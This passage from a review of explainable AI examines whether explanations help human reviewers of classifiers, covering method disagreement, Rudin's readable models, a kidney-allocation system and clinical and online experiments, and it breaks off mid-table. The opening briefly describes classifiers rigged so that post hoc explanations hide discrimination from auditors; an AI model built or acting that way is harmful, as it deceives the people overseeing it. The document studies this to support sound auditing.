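Few hospitals will buy a classifier rigged in this way, but one that nobody has rigged can also behave strangely on unrealistic copies. Its attributions will then reflect behaviour that never occurs with real patients. The threat to auditors is more direct. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), follow-up research found that a company can hide discrimination even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

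### Methods that disagree about the same case

Explanations can also conflict when nobody intends to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

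The researchers then compared six methods. On a neural network that used seven features to rate defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which segments mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and another gradient method showed almost no agreement when compared pixel by pixel (a correlation of 0.001).

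When explanation methods disagreed, practitioners had no good way to choose between them. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

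Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Rawal and colleagues describe a 30-year-old who has a 23.5% probability of diabetes according to a model. In the SHAP explanation, age raises that probability, but in theirs, age lowers it. SHAP estimates how the output changes when the person's age replaces a typical one. Rawal and colleagues' method estimates how learning the person's age should change a guess about the output. Both can be correct, but a reviewer who sees only a red or blue bar next to "age" may read either explanation as a medical reason.

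### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that better post hoc methods can't solve the problem. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, and any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the reviewer doesn't know which tenth, and so can't fully trust it in any given case.

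An explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. The simple model depended on race, but Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges should consider it separately, but many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

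Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. A list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS in one Florida county. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

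She also argues that this is likely elsewhere, because limited data usually allow many different models to be about equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. When Rawal and colleagues trained models to imitate Amazon's product rankings, two were equally accurate, at 69%, but had different SHAP attributions. So even a faithful explanation of one accurate model may not apply to another. This is a problem for anyone who has to explain an imitation because the original is secret.

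Rudin therefore suggests that regulators could bar the use of opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task.

Image classifications are hard to explain because neither a single pixel nor a short list of pixels means anything to a reader. Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network actually calculates its answer from these similarities, and such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that part is still opaque, so a reader can see that it treats two heads as alike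 but not why.

Language models are even harder to replace with readable models. Organisations often use them as classifiers because they lack the labelled data needed to train a readable replacement, and they may have access only through a vendor's interface. Even for tables of data, a readable model can be too large to follow. Rudin herself cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once. A doctor can check any one of the 113 kidney rules but can't keep track of how they all work together. Experiments with reviewers are still needed to find out whether people make good use of readable models.

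### What readability cost in the kidney study

The kidney-allocation system is a good test of Rudin's claim about accuracy because it uses the kind of data for which she expects little loss of accuracy. Each of its two readable models certifies an action if the model's whole confidence interval is on one side of the two-thirds threshold, and otherwise abstains.

The interval is narrower when more kidneys support a rule. Suppose a rule in the decision tree covers 100 kidneys outside the training data, and 55 of them found a taker within 100 offers. The interval runs from 42.3% to 67.1%, which just includes the threshold, so the tree abstains. With 220 out of 400, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from 48.6% to 61.3%, and the tree certifies leaving the normal order. In the other model, a kidney can meet several rules at once. The model combines their intervals into one that runs from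 the lowest limit to the highest, so it certifies an action only if every rule does. If no rule applies, it abstains.

Of the deferred kidneys, 1,043 went undecided because both models abstained and 350 because the models certified opposite actions. The average cost in the table is the average penalty per kidney, calculated with the same penalties that set the threshold.

| Who certified the action | Share of kidneys | Accuracy, readable rules | Accuracy, opaque model | Average cost, readable rules | Average cost, opaque model |
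|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or in conflict (deferred) | 6.5% | – | 70.4% | – | 0.202 |

Across all kidneys, the system's average cost was 9.1% higher than the opaque model's, and about two-thirds of the increase came from the 14.2% of kidneys that only one model certified. When Pollack and colleagues required both certificates, the increase fell to 3.1%, but the system deferred 20.6% of kidneys instead of 6.5%. Both cost increases are calculated with the opaque model deciding the deferred cases. If people decided them, the cost could be higher or lower.

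The table also shows that the opaque model was more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those with one certificate, so the system decided some of the hardest cases itself and sent easier ones to people. This can happen because a certificate applies to the average of a group. In the example with 220 out of 400, leaving the order has the lower expected cost but is the wrong choice for 55% of the kidneys. An operator who wants people to see the hardest cases would need to consider the expected cost of each decision as well as the certificates.

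The readable tree performed slightly worse than the opaque model. Of 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had discarded in the past, the tree marked 1,920 for faster placement and the opaque model marked 2,079. Rudin might object that the tree comes from a 1984 algorithm, which she considers unfair to compare with modern opaque models. An additive model like the one for pneumonia might have closed the gap, but Pollack and colleagues did not test one.

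A rule can also describe the model perfectly and still be medically wrong. In the exploratory audit, the AI agent recommended keeping 62 of the 113 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. If people reviewed every kidney affected by the rules it questioned, the system would settle 81.0% of kidneys instead of 93.5%.

### Testing instead of explaining

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't assure a doctor that a particular prediction is right, and that thorough validation, including on patients from other settings, protects patients better. A heat map shows which region of an image mattered, but the doctor has to guess what the model found there and may well assume it was something sensible.

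Tests at other hospitals did expose the faulty chest X-ray classifiers. Rudin instead draws a lesson in favour of interpretability from the pneumonia classifiers that John Zech studied. One had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from a particular kind of X-ray machine, and she claims that a readable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this. That is plausible for readable models but looks too strong for explained ones, because explanations in the 2022 study of planted artefacts worked poorly for people who didn't know what to look for.

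Validation can miss errors too. If every hospital sends asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, and that care lowers their death rate, a model that rates them as low-risk will pass validation at every hospital. Validation also needs cases with known answers. Rawal and colleagues see explanations as a partial substitute where an organisation has no labelled data, because the organisation can at least use them to check whether a language model relies on sensible features. This check gives weaker evidence than a measured error rate, and it depends on the explanations being faithful to the model.

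Both kinds of check would help with the kidney system. Pollack and colleagues divided donors at random, so the test kidneys came from the same years as the training ones. Yet the share of kidneys accepted within 100 offers fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. Training on earlier years and testing on the latest would show how much the system's performance drops after such a change. Reading the rules would reveal one likely cause of any drop, since some rules apply only to kidneys recovered before 2020.

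## Do explanations make reviewers more accurate on average?

An explanation can be faithful and still do nothing for the person who reads it. Whether it helps is a question for experiments, and researchers who report that explanations "improve accuracy" may have made any of three comparisons:

- people who see an explained prediction against people working without AI
- people who see an explained prediction against people who see only the prediction
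- people and the classifier together against whichever of them is more accurate alone

A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI needs to compare doctors who see the classifier's predictions and explanations with unaided doctors. If it has already chosen a classifier and is deciding whether to add explanations, it needs to compare them with doctors who see only the predictions. The test for complementarity compares them with either unaided doctors or the classifier alone, whichever is more accurate. This test matters most to an operator who could let the classifier decide alone.

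### One experiment, three answers

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from nevi (harmless moles) in magnified photographs. The clinicians first worked without AI, then with a classifier's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The classifier looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation named the features and outlined them in the photograph.

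The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Clinicians with explained AI (73.2%), compared with | Accuracy of the alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 66.2% | +7.0 points |
| Clinicians with the diagnosis alone | 72.3% | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| The classifier alone | 81% | −7.8 points |

Almost all of the seven-point gain came from the diagnosis, so reporting only that gain would give the explanations too much credit. The explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, so measuring only attitudes would also have made the explanations look successful.

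The 81% comes from the classifier's test set of 200 lesions, but it seems to have been about as accurate on the images the clinicians saw. Given its diagnosis but no explanation, clinicians agreed with it on 77.1% of images and were correct on 72.3%. These rates differ only because of the images the classifier got wrong, where clinicians agreed with it 63% of the time and were correct the other 37%. If e is the classifier's error rate, then e × (0.63 − 0.37) should roughly equal 0.771 − 0.723. That makes e about 18%, so the classifier was right on about 82% of the images.

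### When two do better than one

In a task with two categories, a person improves on the classifier only if more than half of their overrides are correct. The clinicians who saw the diagnosis alone overrode it on about 23 of every 100 images. By the same estimate, about 7 of those overrides corrected a mistake and 16 introduced one. They would have done better by accepting every diagnosis, even though the classifier made them more accurate than they were without it.

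In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

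Keeping a human reviewer can make sense even when the reviewer and classifier together are less accurate than the classifier alone. The law may require a human decision, or the operator may want someone who can notice when the classifier stops working. But the operator is then giving up some accuracy to keep a human involved, and should know how much.

### What the meta-analyses found

Experiments on explanations use different tasks and scales, so meta-analyses convert each result into a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points, and 0.1 is a gain of 1 point.

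*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. It compares people's performance when they see an AI prediction with an explanation to their performance with no AI (4,589 participants) and with the prediction alone (7,706 participants). The table also gives results from two smaller meta-analyses, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and an earlier version of Haag's work, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

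| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained AI against no AI | Explained AI against prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The three share some of their studies, so they are not independent confirmation of one another. Adding more studies has made the estimate for explanations more precise but not larger. Haag concludes that most of the gain over unaided work comes from the AI's prediction. The two columns draw on different sets of studies, so subtracting one from the other would give a misleadingly precise figure, but a difference this large is hard to explain any other way.

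With a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 estimate for explanations corresponds to a 0.9-point increase in accuracy. In the earlier example, where reviewers decided 1,000 of 10,000 cases and the system made 350 errors, that increase would prevent nine of those errors.

The effect also varies widely between settings. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For explanations compared with the prediction alone, the interval is −0.59 to 0.74, or between a loss of about six points of accuracy and a gain of about seven on the same assumption. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that explanations will make no difference in a particular clinic or bank.

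Neither Schemmer and colleagues' average nor Haag's isolates what an explanation adds to a prediction shown with a confidence score. Schemmer and colleagues counted some displays of the classifier's confidence as explanations, whereas Haag counted predictions shown with a confidence score as predictions without explanations.

### Better studies find smaller gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias. The most common problem was missing information about how researchers had assigned participants to groups. In some studies, researchers had excluded participants after assigning them or had not published an analysis plan in advance. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk. These ratings were fairly lenient, since a study whose only fault was a missing plan still counted as low risk.

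| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag reports the middle result as statistically significant, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero. The overall pattern doesn't depend on that result. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect of explanations falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant (−0.01 to 0.15). The benefit of predictions, by contrast, does not shrink in the more careful studies. In the comparison with no AI, low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

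The effect did not differ significantly among three kinds of explanation. Explanations that score the input features, as LIME and SHAP do, had an effect of 0.11, and explanations that show similar cases had an effect of 0.07. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the case that would reverse the prediction, had an effect of −0.02. Most of the studies used post hoc methods, so these averages provide little evidence about Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models with readable ones.

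### Clinical experiments with the explanation shown last

In a second melanoma study, explanations did raise accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first diagnosed the images with the classifier's prediction. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images in the same order with both the prediction and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

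With 16 images, each additional correct answer adds 6.25 points, so the average dermatologist gained a little less than half a correct answer. Most of the evidence comes from the 51 who took part online, whose accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. The other 25 worked on site and improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. That increase was not statistically significant, but a real gain of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

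Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the 2024 one did not. The new classifier was more accurate. The dermatologists saw only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, while the earlier clinicians saw all of them, including doubtful ones. Unlike the earlier clinicians, they also didn't have to rate their confidence and trust for every image. These all changed at once, so we can't tell from the two studies which of them mattered.

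Nobody in the 2025 study worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how much the predictions helped. The classifier alone had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, so the dermatologists probably still did worse than the classifier. But it scored 76.9% on images from a clinic that the researchers had kept out of the training data, and at such a clinic the dermatologists might be more accurate than the classifier.

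A study of brain scans had a similar result to the first melanoma study. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

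Elsewhere in the same review, Ud Din and colleagues cite the full rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a case where explanations improved decisions. They count positive effects in 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly, but some studies compared explained AI with no AI, and others compared it with unexplained AI. So we can't tell from the count how often the explanations themselves helped. The studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians each.

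Two of the stronger studies in the review were less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanations written by a language model

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of order by assigning each radiologist to a single condition. The 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses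 with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists' gain over no AI | 95% confidence interval | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step argument | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% |

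The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the near-bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2), a much larger gain than the meta-analyses would lead one to expect. The group with the ranked list did worse than the near-bare group, even though the list gave more reasons. The list's first suggestion was also less accurate than the near-bare diagnosis, although the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.

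The last column makes it hard to credit the explanation itself for any improvement. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, and here the step-by-step version got one more case right out of 20. If radiologists followed the model's answer on that case and would otherwise have missed it, that case alone would add five percentage points to their accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format in a statistical model that allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The researchers then looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step argument and 89.6% with a diagnosis and almost no explanation, and the researchers found no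 significant effect of the argument. They note that this test excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. The experiment is good evidence that the step-by-step output as a whole helped radiologists, but weaker evidence that reading the argument helped them.

### How the designs shape the results

| Experiment | Reviewers | Cases each | Order | AI's own accuracy | Gain from the explanation |
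|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 116 | About 15 | Explanation last | 81% | 0.9 points |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 76 | 16 | Explanation last | 86.5% | 2.8 points* |
| Neurosurgery | 35 | 25 | Explanation last | – | 0.8 points |
| Radiology, 2026 | 101 | 20 | Separate groups | 75% without, 80% with | 7.2 points* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

Testing the same people twice makes a small gain easier to detect, because each person serves as their own comparison. But if the explanation always comes last, practice may account for some of the gain, or tiredness may hide one. In the 2025 melanoma study, the dermatologists may also have remembered some of the images. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising scans they have seen before, but that research was on radiology. The study could have separated these effects from that of the explanations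 by including a group that saw the bare predictions both times, or by showing half the dermatologists the explanations first. Both Schemmer and colleagues and Haag left out studies that tested the same people under several conditions, so their averages would have excluded these melanoma and neurosurgery designs.

The last phase of the 2024 melanoma study added the classifier's confidence as well as its explanation, so even the 0.9-point difference can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

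All of these results are less certain than one would expect from the number of reviewers, because the studies used few cases. The significance test in the 2025 melanoma study accounts for differences between dermatologists but not for the choice of images. The 76 dermatologists saw only 48 different images in total, and the gain might have been different with another 48. In the radiology experiment, everyone saw the same 20 cases, so a single extra correct answer from GPT-4 makes a large difference.

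The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help experienced clinicians more. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely did such examinations were the most accurate when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. Explanations made of technical features may be easier to use for clinicians who know the terms. In the 2025 study, experience made no difference (a correlation of −0.08), but the researchers measured it in years as a dermatologist, and a dermatologist can work for years without often examining magnified images.

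When an AI is usually right, an explanation can raise average accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more, even if they understand nothing about the case. The AI was right on at least three-quarters of the cases in every study for which the table gives its accuracy. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians' agreement with the classifier rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when they saw the explanations. On cases sent to people because the AI's confidence was low, more agreement would help less and could do harm, as predictions without explanations did in the Serengeti experiment.

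## Do explanations help reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes?

Operators employ reviewers to catch the classifier's errors, but average accuracy doesn't show how many they catch. The over-reliance rate does, because it is the share of the classifier's wrong predictions that reviewers follow. The under-reliance rate is the share of its right predictions that they reject. Reviewers rely on the classifier appropriately when both rates are low.

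In the earlier example, reviewers with 85% accuracy let 100 of the classifier's 300 errors stand and overturned 50 of its 700 correct predictions, so their over-reliance rate was 33% and their under-reliance rate 7%. Suppose explanations make them agree with the classifier more often, so that they let 130 errors stand but overturn only 20 correct predictions. They still make 150 mistakes, so their accuracy is still 85%, but their over-reliance rate has risen to 43%.

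With two categories and a classifier that is right on a share p of the cases, a reviewer's accuracy is

p × (1 − under-reliance rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance rate).

Average accuracy is a weaker measure of whether people catch a classifier's errors when the classifier is more accurate. If the classifier is right 70% of the time, a one-point fall in under-reliance can offset a 2.3-point rise in over-reliance. If it is right 95% of the time, the same fall can offset a 19-point rise.

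### Measures that miss over-reliance

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) looked for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and found 22. They excluded several others that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched to its answer. Agreement goes up whether people follow more right predictions or more wrong ones. Trust ratings have a similar problem, because someone can trust an accurate system and follow it every time without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so there is little evidence of this kind about professional reviewers.

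Some experiments can't measure over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with the advice more would have raised their accuracy.

An over-reliance rate needs a baseline, because reviewers may make the same mistake as the classifier without seeing its prediction, as participants in the Serengeti experiment often did. Researchers can account for this by asking people to answer before they see the prediction, or by comparing groups that see the same predictions with and without explanations.

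### Heat maps that pointed at the wrong thing

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that should have revealed that a model was faulty. As in the researchers' later study of withheld predictions, the patients had respiratory failure, and participants judged how likely each of the same three conditions was to be the cause. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They had the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

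Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. An ordinary model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

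The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, judging three conditions in each of three patients, so an 11.3-point fall in accuracy is about one extra mistake per clinician. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have, which lowered specificity.

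The heat maps reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Heat maps might therefore prevent more than half of the loss caused by a biased model, or they might add to it. Even the most favourable figure would leave clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI, although the researchers had chosen explanations that they thought nobody could miss.

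Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to realise that the model is using something irrelevant, and then disregard a prediction that may look plausible for an elderly patient. Radiologists might do this better than the clinicians in the study. The participants were also younger than average, had only three patients on which to notice a biased model, and answered an online survey instead of treating real people.

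These heat maps did not make the harm visibly worse, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, attribute this to people focusing on the model's reasoning instead of the case itself. The model was transparent, so an unfaithful explanation can't have been the cause. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one, as Rudin proposes, would not remove this problem.

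### Insulin doses with shuffled explanations

The heat maps accurately showed that a model was using the wrong features. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested the reverse situation, a working model with a false explanation. The model recommends an insulin dose rather than a category, but the doctor, like a reviewer, must decide whether to accept the recommendation or change it.

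Eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with both the recommendation and a genuine explanation. On average, their doses differed from those of a panel of specialists by 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The doctors' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

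Each explanation listed ten features, such as a recent blood glucose reading, and how much each contributed to the dose. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions without the doctors' knowledge so that they no longer matched the features, and experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The explanations then helped the doctors less and in some cases harmed their decisions, especially those of the junior doctors.

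This suggests that the doctors read the explanations. If they had only been reassured that the system gave reasons, the shuffled lists should have worked as well as the genuine ones. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations with no useful content increased trust, so people may not always read carefully.

This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from eight doctors and ten cases, and the researchers report no significance test. Their measure of benefit also combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who gave the right dose but became less confident after seeing a nonsense explanation would count as having benefited less, even though losing confidence was sensible. And since the researchers did not plant any wrong doses, the test can't show whether genuine explanations help doctors catch them. The main risk it suggests is under-reliance,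 because a bad explanation could lead a doctor to change a good dose.

The researchers also adjusted their explanations to agree with medical knowledge, which could make errors harder to catch. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved the day before, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen. The original explanation listed this as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, and the adjusted one listed it as a reason for a higher dose. If the model really had lowered the dose for that reason, the original explanation was faithful and would have given a doctor grounds to reject the recommendation, while the adjusted one would have hidden the error.

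### Written explanations of used-car prices

Language models can explain a prediction in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to understand than a heat map. Three papers from 2026 tested whether these explanations improve decisions, and their results differ.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were professionals. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model's advice was right on 75% of them.

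The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the advice with or without a written explanation. Accuracy rose from about 62.4% to 65.4% with explanations, and the odds of a correct decision were 16% higher. This result is only just statistically significant. The researchers had predicted an improvement and registered a one-sided test in advance, which gave p = 0.025. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, however, runs from 1.00 to 1.33.

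| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 69.9% | 74.6%* |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Participants improved because they followed more of the right advice, but they caught no more of the wrong advice. Their over-reliance rate rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be chance. The interval is wide, and is compatible with anything from a fall to about 56% to a rise to about 69%.

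Participants would have done better by always accepting the advice. They overrode it on 30.5% of listings, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The experiment also tested another kind of transparency. Besides the model's overall advice, half the participants saw its separate outputs for the photographs and the specifications. This made them follow more of the right advice (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but override less of the wrong advice (35.8% instead of 41.9%), both significant changes. Changes of this size would have lowered accuracy if the advice had been right on fewer than about 55% of the listings. Routing cases by confidence can bring the share of right advice close to that level, as it did in the Serengeti experiment.

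The whole effect came from listings where the two separate conclusions agreed. Seeing the agreement reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing a conflict made no difference to what they did. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the conclusions agreed, which meant that agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Both conclusions also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

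### Explanations written to persuade

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short description whether somebody earned above a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made predictions that were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

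Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw explanations than when they saw only its prediction, but the increase was significant only for the neutral style. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

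When the researchers separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the increase in reliance appeared to come from wrong predictions. Participants who saw no explanation followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and this gap was smaller among those who saw explanations. That would explain why greater reliance on a fairly accurate AI did not raise accuracy. But the analysis was exploratory, and the overall accuracy figures can't confirm it. Even if people followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, and the AI was right on 70% of cases, accuracy would rise by only two points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

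Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Reviewers who never get this feedback might find it even harder to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with university students. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines written by a language model.

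| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving their accuracy (p = 0.960). In a separate analysis of puzzles the AI got wrong, students were right on 33.7% both before and after the explanation, so overall it neither helped them find these errors nor led them to abandon correct answers. However, a group of 27 could be too small to detect a modest effect in either direction.

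In a second study, with 100 students and a new selection of puzzles, the AI was wrong on four of ten. Students who saw written explanations replaced its wrong answers with right ones 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. Differences among the groups with AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The groups received answers from different models, so they did not have the same errors to correct.

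The third study is the strongest evidence here that explanations can help people catch mistakes. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from ChatGPT-5. Each question asked them to analyse a short argument, and ChatGPT-5 was again wrong on four of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
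|---|---|---|---|
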